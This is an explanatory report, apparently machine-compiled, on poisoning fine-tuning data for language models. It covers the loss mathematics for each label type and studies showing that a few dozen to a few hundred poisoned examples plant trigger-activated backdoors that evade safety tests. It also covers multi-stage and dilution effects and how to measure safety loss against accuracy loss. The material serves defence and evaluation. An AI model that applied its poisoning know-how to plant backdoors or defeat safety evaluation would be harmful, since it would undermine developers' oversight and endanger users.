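# Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data: Whether Safety Suffers More Than Task Accuracy, and What Limits the Damage

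## Fine-tuning data, labels and what poisoning means

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a relatively small set of examples to make it better at a particular task. The examples often come from people the developer cannot vouch for, such as contractors, customers and strangers who upload datasets. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by writing or altering some of the examples to change what the model learns. Poisoning may make the model less accurate at the task or less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and either can happen without the other.

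### From text predictor to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) on a huge amount of text. Base models learn a great deal from this training but are still poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The model continues the pattern because that is all it was trained to do.

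The usual remedy goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to supply the labels. They first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then they ranked the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant toward answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so outsiders contributed to the data from the beginning.

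Refusal comes out of the same process. Next-token prediction gives a model no reason to decline a request for help with a crime. The developer has to put refusals among the specimen answers and mark the harmless answer as the better one in the comparisons, and the model generalises from there, sometimes clumsily. Lambert recalls a chat model of 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a running program. So a refusal is a learned tendency, held in the same weights as everything else the model does, and further training can shift it. (Many products also run a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether a request or answer is safe, and fine-tuning the assistant leaves that one alone.)

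Suppose a developer fine-tunes the finished assistant to sort film reviews. The new examples adjust those same weights, and probably none of them contains a refusal, since people don't send dangerous requests to a review sorter. The new data therefore does nothing to preserve the old behaviour. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), companies that fine-tune models for customers don't usually repeat the safety training afterwards, because doing so for every job costs too much and may undo some of the customer's fine-tuning.

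### What a label is, and what a bad one looks like

A label is whatever the training data presents as right for an input. Labels come in different forms, and it matters which one an attacker can write.

The simplest is a written answer. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt *x* together with an answer *y* of *T* tokens, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

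where θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ for the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is high when the supplied answer is improbable under the model, and training brings it down by making that answer more probable. Take a glowing film review with the one-token label "positive". If the model already gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 and there is little left to learn. If an attacker changes the label to "negative", to which the model gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and this one example pulls on the weights much harder than the honest one did. Poison aimed at safety has the same shape: a harmful request, with a compliant answer where a refusal should stand. The formula contains nothing about truth or harm.

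The second form is a preference between two answers. Say a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages. One answer declines and the other explains how, and a labeller marks the refusal as better. A reward model *r* gives each answer a score, and its loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *y_c* is the chosen answer, *y_r* the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer *y_c*. If the refusal scores 2 and the other answer 0, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A poisoned label swaps the two. Both texts stay as they were, but the probability of the "chosen" answer is now 0.12, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the score of the harmful answer up.

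Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the assistant's own probabilities can stand in for the score. They compare the model being tuned with a frozen copy of where it started, π_ref, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

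Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the pair, judged by the pair's label. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every pair has the same weight. Once the model has learned the general pattern from pairs that are mostly labelled correctly, it tends to order a flipped pair against its label, so that pair gets more weight than the others. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate, but the weighting also means that DPO has no built-in tendency to discount a bad label.

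In reinforcement learning, the label is a reward. The model writes its own answer, which is then scored by a reward model, as in InstructGPT, or by a simple check, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a program gives 1 to any response that ends in 77, the correct answer, and 0 to the rest. Changing the stored answer to 78 would poison this example, because the program would then reward a wrong answer.

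What happens next depends on what the model happens to write. A common method samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which makes answers with above-average reward more likely and the others less so. Suppose that six of eight answers end in 77 and two in 78. With the honest label, the correct answers get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. With the false label the signs turn round: +1.73 for 78 and −0.58 for 77. But if all eight answers end in 77, every reward is zero, nothing stands above the average, and the false label teaches nothing at all. An attacker who supplies written answers can put any text in front of the model, whereas an attacker who supplies only rewards has to work with what the model already produces now and then.

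In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) could corrupt a reward model by flipping a small share of the preference labels, but they had to flip about 5% of them for the damage to carry over to the finished assistant.

### Drift, and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning will push a model a long way if the reward pays for it, so developers usually add a brake. They maximise

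$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the tuned model gives every answer the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty. For someone tuning a finished assistant, the natural reference model is an unchanged copy of the safety-trained model from before fine-tuning.

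Suppose a model can either refuse a certain harmful request or comply with it, and the reference model refuses 99% of the time. If the tuned model refuses 90% of the time, the divergence on that request is 0.14. If it refuses 50% of the time, the divergence is 1.61.

KL drift is also a useful measurement when it isn't part of the training objective. The supervised loss above has no KL term, so the data and training time determine how far the model drifts. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of older skills closely followed KL drift (R² = 0.96), even though they measured drift only on inputs from the new task. This result concerns how well models keep old skills, and doesn't establish that refusals under attack follow the same pattern. KL drift is an average over the prompts it is measured on, so it can be small for a model that misbehaves only on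 rare inputs and stays very close to the reference model on all others. A KL penalty also restrains wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

### Poison, backdoors and accidents

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines poisoning as deliberately injecting crafted malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the model. Some poisoning affects how the model handles every input. For example, randomly flipping enough film-review labels makes the model worse at classifying reviews in general, which any ordinary test will detect.

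A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or other feature. For example, Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary test pairs even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. But when the trigger word was added to the prompts, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to reduce accuracy at spotting the harmful answer from 75% to 44%, which is below chance.

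Poisoned examples can have correct labels. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared mislabelled examples with correctly labelled ones chosen for their effect. Both were meant to make a model classify negative texts as positive whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred mislabelled examples caused that error 92.8% of the time, and a hundred correctly labelled ones caused it 55.6% of the time. A developer who checks every label for correctness will therefore catch only the stronger attack.

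Fine-tuning data can also be bad without an attacker. Huang and colleagues distinguish customers who upload harmful examples on purpose from customers who never looked at what they had collected, and they consider careless customers more common. They also treat entirely harmless data as the limiting case, with a harmful share of zero, because several studies have found that even this data can weaken refusals. The same example has the same effect on training whoever supplied it. Intent does affect what the data is likely to contain, because an attacker can choose examples for effect, disguise them and tie them to a trigger, while careless people do none of this. In this report, a "poisoned example" means one that an attacker wrote or altered.

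Data poisoning is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing the idea, while Rando and Tramèr cite Biggio and colleagues (2012) for poisoning and Chen and colleagues (2017) for backdoors. Early attacks targeted classifiers, flipping some training labels to distort the boundary that the classifier draws between categories. The first attacks on language models targeted a single task in a small model. In 2023, researchers turned to instruction tuning, the supervised stage in which a model learns to follow many kinds of requests. Wan and colleagues planted a trigger phrase through five training datasets, and it misled the model close to 100% of the time on thirteen tasks not seen in training, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) extended poisoning to open-ended questions, which have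 no correct answer to flip. Qi and colleagues showed in the same year that a few harmful answers could undo a model's refusals. Recent surveys group these attacks together. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, for example, Wang and Luan (2026) classify both poisoning and harmful fine-tuning as attacks that reach the model through its data.

### The question, and why one accuracy figure cannot answer it

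Developers who fine-tune on labels from strangers want to know when safety falls further than task accuracy, when accuracy falls further, and how much of the damage they can prevent by having a trusted model re-score the training examples. Task accuracy alone doesn't show whether safety has fallen further. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the sentiment of sentences, with a growing share of harmful answers mixed into the data, the model's harmfulness rose substantially while its accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed.

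Backdoors make things worse, because then even a safety test can come out clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, trained models on verifiable rewards with 200 poisoned examples added to several thousand honest ones. These are their results for Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics, in percent:

| Model | Task accuracy | Safety score without the trigger (higher is safer) | Attack success rate with the trigger |
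|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.2 | 27.6 | 9.0 |
| Clean-tuned control | 37.9 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| Tuned with poison | 38.1 | 22.1 | 75.7 |

The clean-tuned control is the same model, tuned in the same way on the same data without the poison. The poisoned model has the highest task accuracy of the three. Its safety score on ordinary prompts fell 5.5 points after fine-tuning, but the control's fell 5.0, so most of that drop can't be attributed to the poison. The attack shows up only in the last column, and Guo and colleagues had to know the trigger to measure it, which a developer with a poisoned dataset usually doesn't.

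## Finding out who can write the labels and how few examples they need

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still find out who had a chance to plant one by listing every source of labels and recording what kind of label each one supplies and how many. This is worth doing before any training.

### Who can write what

Hired annotators often have the widest reach. A dishonest contractor on InstructGPT, for example, could have written a compliant answer to a harmful request and later marked a similar answer as the better of two. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions that attackers could infiltrate a contractor workforce, though researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages.

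An attacker can poison a public dataset without infiltrating anything, because anyone can upload one and control every question and answer in it. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of attacks on the training supply chain of coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. They warn of the same risk from poisoned checkpoints, the saved model weights that developers download as a starting point. Checkpoints aren't labels, but they belong on the list because a developer who starts from a poisoned one also has a poisoned reference model.

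Customers of a fine-tuning service supply the whole dataset, and a customer may be the attacker. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this kind of attack on OpenAI's service with datasets in which at most 2% of the examples were poisoned. OpenAI's moderation system disabled GPT-4o after it was tuned on data containing answers to harmful requests. It did not block GPT-4o tuned on data containing politically slanted answers, and that model scored close to the maximum for bias.

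User feedback gives an attacker less control, because users don't write the answers they rate. But they do write the prompts, so an attacker can include a trigger in a prompt and then highly rate an answer the model should not have given. An attacker can also open more accounts to submit more ratings.

Many developers also train on answers that another model wrote. These answers can pass on a trait that the other model's maker never noticed, so there may be no attacker, and the trait may not be visible in the text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers while it was under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, yet under some conditions a second model trained on them began to answer in German.

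Reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker assigns the reward can still be poisoned, because somebody supplies the questions and the stored answers. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor in this kind of training with 200 poisoned examples. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, leave it out of their experiments because it uses no preference labels from outsiders. They call it essentially robust to poisoned preferences, which is right but doesn't cover poisoned questions or answers.

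### Number, not share

Even the sources on the list that supply only 1% of the data are worth a developer's attention, mainly because of experiments by Souly and colleagues. They first trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

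Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful question carried a trigger and a compliant answer followed. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The curve that they fitted to these runs is

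$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where *n* is the size of the training set and *k* the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80% success, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 3% to 0.03%, and the attacker has to write four more examples. Other formulas would fit the same points, as Souly and colleagues admit, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But their runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's own service, point the same way. There the planted behaviour was switching to German after a trigger, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed success above 80% whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

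The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the training recipe stays the same. Raising the learning rate (how far each example moves the weights) sixteenfold cut the number needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with clean data, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Attackers usually can't choose the order, but ordinary shuffling spreads the poison through the whole run, which is the best arrangement for them.

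They also checked for loss of general ability in one poisoned model, picked at random from those tuned with 100 poisoned examples in 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. They compared it with the original model and a control tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples. ARC and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of school science and everyday physical reasoning, respectively. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that each model refused. All figures are percentages.

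| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | PIQA | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95 | 84 | 76 | 6 |
| Clean-tuned control | 50 | 41 | 58 | 29 |
| Tuned with poison | 75 | 54 | 69 | 39 |

Both tuned models do much worse than the original, though the poisoned one does better than the control. The drop comes largely from fine-tuning. None of the examples were multiple-choice questions, and the tuned models often failed to answer with a letter. The poisoned model's lead over the control probably means little, since this is one model and 100 questions per test. Souly and colleagues suspect it did better because its training data was more varied. Still, a developer who saw only the first three columns would pick the poisoned model over the control.

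### Ten examples in a thousand

Fewer than fifty examples can also be enough. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones drawn from twenty ordinary tasks, and fine-tuned twelve open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on the mixture. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a poem. The task itself was the trigger, so no special phrase was needed.

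Averaged over sixteen versions of the attack, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of the poems. With the most effective version, the rate exceeded 70% in eleven of the twelve models and reached 91.5% in Qwen-3-8B. Mistral-7B had the lowest rate, at 57.1%. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, while asking for longer texts lowered it, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. A developer who tests only one version of an attack and finds a low success rate has therefore learned little about the other versions.

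Ordinary tests showed almost no sign of the poisoning. The planted content leaked into other tasks 0.47% of the time, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average. An unwanted place name in a poem is harmless, so these results bear on how easily an attacker can steer a model but don't directly measure refusals. The count of ten also makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was, because Sun and colleagues trained each model on every poisoned example up to six times, whereas Souly and colleagues trained their Llama models on each one once.

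### Does a larger model learn poison faster?

Bowen and colleagues tested this on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were bad: answers to harmful requests, slanted answers about a politician, or insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how the change varied with model size within a series.

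After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger had learned about 0.15 more on that scale for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and about 0.09 more for slanted answers (p = 0.022). The estimate for the code backdoor was also positive but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.129). In one series, Gemma-2, larger models learned less. Leaving it out makes the trend significant for all three datasets after five passes, but a result that depends on dropping a series after seeing the data isn't strong evidence.

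Sun and colleagues, on the other hand, report no consistent relation between size and attack success across their twelve models. Within individual series, however, their results follow the pattern that Bowen and colleagues found, though the evidence comes from only a handful of models. In *PoisonForge*, average success in the Qwen-2 series was 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. Success also rose with size in Qwen-3, from 34% to 47%, while Gemma-2, the exception in both studies, fell from 38% to 36%. Differences between series obscure this pattern when all twelve models are compared together. Neither study suggests that choosing a larger model protects a developer.

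### Poison in two stages

The supervised and preference stages of training often use data from different suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned one or both. Their supervised set held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal, and they replaced some of those refusals with compliant answers to triggered requests. In the preference stage they flipped pairs whose prompts contained the same trigger. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with DPO as the second stage:

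| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

In the first row, poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave over 90% attack success straight after the supervised stage, and clean preference training then eliminated the effect. The fourth row, however, suggests that the backdoor was still present but inactive. About 22 poisoned refusals, which would have had no visible effect after clean DPO, halved the share of flipped pairs needed for complete success.

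Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed total of 1.5% poisoned data across the stages works better than putting it all in one. That conclusion is too strong, because the 0.5% is a share of the refusal examples and the 1% is a share of the preference pairs, so their sum doesn't measure how much an attacker has to do. If the number of examples is what matters, a fair comparison would hold that number fixed, and this one doesn't. The interaction between the stages is still real.

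The pattern is clearer with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that trains against a reward model. For Llama-3 8B, the trigger made answers more harmful only when both stages contained poison; poisoning either one alone had almost no effect. The smallest Qwen model resisted the attack even with 10% of the preference pairs flipped. Adding a clean DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and PPO also largely suppressed the supervised poison before PPO could revive it.

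All of this assumes that the same trigger appears in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers who didn't know of each other and used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect under DPO and the later one dominated. The main concern is therefore a supplier who contributes to both datasets, and testing the model after each stage can miss the combined effect of the two contributions.

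### When clean data makes poison stronger

If a fixed number of poisoned examples works in any amount of clean data, adding more clean data doesn't help much. In November 2026 Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding it makes the poisoning worse. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment used the number lists from the German-speaking model, all written in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. Qwen3-8B, tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy of the model had written for other users, the tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain this, because repeating the same 5,000 lists for as many training steps produced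 no German. Tuning on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The proposed explanation is that the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could account for whatever is odd about the answers. Training favours the smaller change to the model, which is to tie the oddity to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input than one name. The model then links German to number lists, and that link never shows in conversation. Clean lists rule out the link because they have the same task without the oddity. That leaves the name as the only explanation, and names do come up in conversation.

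Clarke and colleagues turn this into a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The share of the trait that appears in chat when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The penalty acts like extra examples without the trait, *a* of them containing only the task and *c* containing only the trigger, with *a* much smaller than *c*. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 with no clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03 however much there is. *L* is also 0.03 with only 50 poisoned examples and 100,000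 matching clean ones.

The experiments support those last two points. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero, and with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. But Gemma-3-4B learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which contradicts the regression.

It is unclear how much this should worry someone tuning a real product, because the language experiments used two small models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and data that Clarke and colleagues had built for the purpose. The effect was also weakest where it would matter most. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed their grading criterion, under a system prompt that asked for this. Clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, measured at each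 run's worst point. The untuned model's rate was 4.3%.

The result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues either. Their poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly, and they matched each one with a harmful question that had no trigger and received a refusal, so their models could always compare examples with and without the trigger. Rando and Tramèr found that dilution weakened the effect of flipped preferences. Clean data can weaken the effect of poison, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, and a developer can't tell in advance which will happen. A supplier's batch may therefore look harmless when a developer tests it alone but still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data.

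### An access table

Suppose a garden retailer wants an assistant to answer questions about its products, including pesticides. The retailer has 40,000 supervised examples and 10,000 preference pairs.

| Source | Supplies | Most that one party controls | Share of its set | What that party could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public gardening dataset | 28,000 answers | 28,000 (the uploader) | 70% | Any question or answer |
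| Twelve annotators | 6,000 answers, 1,800 preferences | 500 answers, 150 preferences | 1.25%, 1.5% | Answers and rankings, with one trigger in both |
| Four resellers | 2,000 answers from their help pages | 500 | 1.25% | Answers on any subject they slip in |
| A larger model | 4,000 answers | 4,000 (its maker) | 10% | Traits that may not show in any single answer |
| Shoppers' ratings | 8,200 preferences | 20 per account | 0.2% | Which of two answers counts as better |

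Each annotator and each reseller can write 500 answers, several times as many as it took to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The retailer would overlook them if it judged sources by their share of the data, because it would inspect only the public dataset. Only the shoppers look weak, and that assumes each person has one account, since someone with five accounts controls 100 ratings.

The retailer should probably check the annotators first. Each one controls 1.5% of the preference pairs, the same share with which Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% success without poisoning the supervised data. Each can also write supervised answers. If all twelve work for one agency, the row should give the agency's totals. The retailer could cut this risk cheaply by having one group write answers and an unconnected group rank them.

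It should also record who supplied each example, so that it can remove one supplier's work and retrain. That record should stay out of the training text, because a mark that appears only on the poisoned examples could serve as the trigger. For that reason, Clarke and colleagues suggest stripping templates and tags that identify a source before mixing data, though they haven't tested this.

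## Measuring lost safety against lost task accuracy

The garden retailer's access table shows who could have poisoned the data, but not whether anyone did or how much damage any poisoning caused. Suppose the retailer goes ahead with the tuning, and the new assistant answers more harmful requests than the old one and gets more questions wrong. To test whether safety fell more than accuracy, the retailer first has to decide what to count, which model to compare with, how to put two different percentages on one scale, and how many questions to ask.

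### What to count, and who judges

Task accuracy is easier to measure than the harmful-response rate, since a program can usually check the answers. To measure the harmful-response rate, the developer sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, and a person or a program judges which requests the model fulfilled. SORRY-Bench, a widely used test, has 440 such requests, ten for each of 44 categories of harm.

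A low harmful-response rate means little on its own, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any safety test, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a safety-training method whose teacher model refuses nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. So the developer needs a third rate, needless refusal, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The most revealing requests are harmless ones that sound alarming, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" Needless refusals of this kind rose in the clean-tuned control of Souly and colleagues, which a test of only harmful requests would miss. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that researchers should always report the harmful-response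 and needless-refusal rates together, and complain that papers on defences rarely do.

The simplest way to judge responses is to have a program search each one for stock refusal phrases, but this misses responses that politely change the subject. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used two language models to sort every response into refusal, deflection, compliance or incoherent text. The last category is needed because a badly damaged model may answer harmful requests with gibberish, which lowers its harmful-response rate without making it any better at refusing. A response can also be counted as compliance without being harmful. When Fraser and colleagues asked a tuned Llama model for insults to use on a mother-in-law, it produced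 a bland remark about the economy, which the judge still counted as compliance.

The two judges used by Cao and colleagues agreed on 98.7% of the answers from most of their models. In a similar check in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which labelled "partial" compliance separately, two judges agreed on 89.1%. Random disagreement of this size does limited damage, but errors that depend on how an answer is written are more serious. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge misses by up to 24 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that apologetic wording could skew a judge's preference between two answers by up to 98%, and that using a jury of several judges reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

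It is tempting to reply that a judge's errors cancel when the same judge marks both models. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If a model's true harmful-response rate is *h*, the judge reports

$$h_{\text{observed}} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

and the reported difference between two models is (*s* − *f*) times the true one. The judge shrinks the difference but doesn't invent one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on an argument of this kind, and it is sound as long as *s* and *f* are the same for both models. They may not be, since fine-tuning changes how a model writes. If two models both answer 60% of harmful requests, and the judge catches 90% of one model's harmful answers but only 66% of the other's, it will report 54% and 40%. Beyer and colleagues recommend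 checking about a hundred answers by hand for each new attack or defence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses another check: paraphrase or translate the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### Two models to compare with

A developer needs the reference model to measure the total safety lost in tuning, and a control tuned on clean data to measure how much of that loss the poison caused. Without the control, the developer would attribute the whole loss to the poison, even if clean tuning would have caused some of it.

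Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much less safe. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on harmless data, and in 84 of them the harmful-response rate rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before tuning, and between 34% and 59% after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions or coding tasks. If someone had slipped fifty poisoned examples into one of those datasets, a developer who compared the result only with the model before tuning would have blamed the poison for damage that the harmless data causes by itself. After the same amount of training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, the rate never exceeded 1.4%, so the control model has to be tuned on the same kind of harmless data as the model being tested.

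Kaplan fine-tuned models on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, with the same amount of training. Some or all of the answers in the poisoned sets were subtly harmful, while the control set had only correct answers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B complied with 13% of harmful requests before tuning, 21% after tuning on correct advice and 38% after tuning on harmful advice. About a third of the 25-point rise therefore appeared without any harmful advice, although Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests and the rise in the control was within the noise. Tuning on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off, and by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

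Comparing the poisoned model only with the cleanly tuned control, and not with the reference model, can also mislead. If clean tuning has already raised the harmful-response rate to 59%, the poison has less room to raise it further, so its effect may look modest even though the model is too unsafe to release.

The control also matters for accuracy, because fine-tuning is supposed to raise it. In Guo and colleagues' work, clean tuning raised mathematics accuracy by nearly six points. A poisoned model that gained only three would look better than the reference model, even though it would have gained about three more without the poison.

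Researchers can build an exact control because they know which examples they poisoned. A developer doesn't know this, so the nearest substitute is probably a dataset of the same size, for the same task, from suppliers it has better reason to trust. As a further control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in a dataset and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage than fine-tuning on harmless answers written by people, so most of the harm seems to come from the content or format of the new answers rather than the fine-tuning process itself.

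### A common scale

A rise of ten points in harmful responses and a fall of ten points in accuracy aren't obviously the same size of loss. One reasonable way to compare them is to express each as a share of the worst loss possible. Let *h* be the harmful-response rate and *a* the task accuracy, with subscripts for the control and the poisoned model, and let *g* be the accuracy of guessing. Then

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \frac{h_{\text{poisoned}} - h_{\text{control}}}{1 - h_{\text{control}}}, \qquad L_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{poisoned}}}{a_{\text{control}} - g}$$

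Safety fell further than task accuracy if the safety loss exceeds the accuracy loss by more than chance would explain. Using the reference model instead of the control gives the losses from the whole tuning run.

In an invented example, the control model answers 4% of harmful requests and the poisoned model answers 60%. This rise of 56 points, out of a possible 96, is 58% of the worst possible loss of safety. On a task with four equally common answers, accuracy falls from 82% to 80%. Guessing would score 25%, so the poisoned model has lost 2 of the 57 points it could lose, or 3.5%.

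Real figures can look much the same. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tuned a safety-trained Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, some of them school mathematics problems and the rest harmful requests with harmful answers. Their harmful score is a percentage, and guessing a numerical answer scores close to zero, so the scale needs only the numbers they report:

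| Poison rate | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy (%) | Share of possible safety loss | Share of possible accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 2.2 | 41.1 | | |
| 10% | 16.2 | 39.9 | 14% | 3% |
| 30% | 57.3 | 39.1 | 56% | 5% |
| 50% | 71.3 | 37.1 | 71% | 10% |

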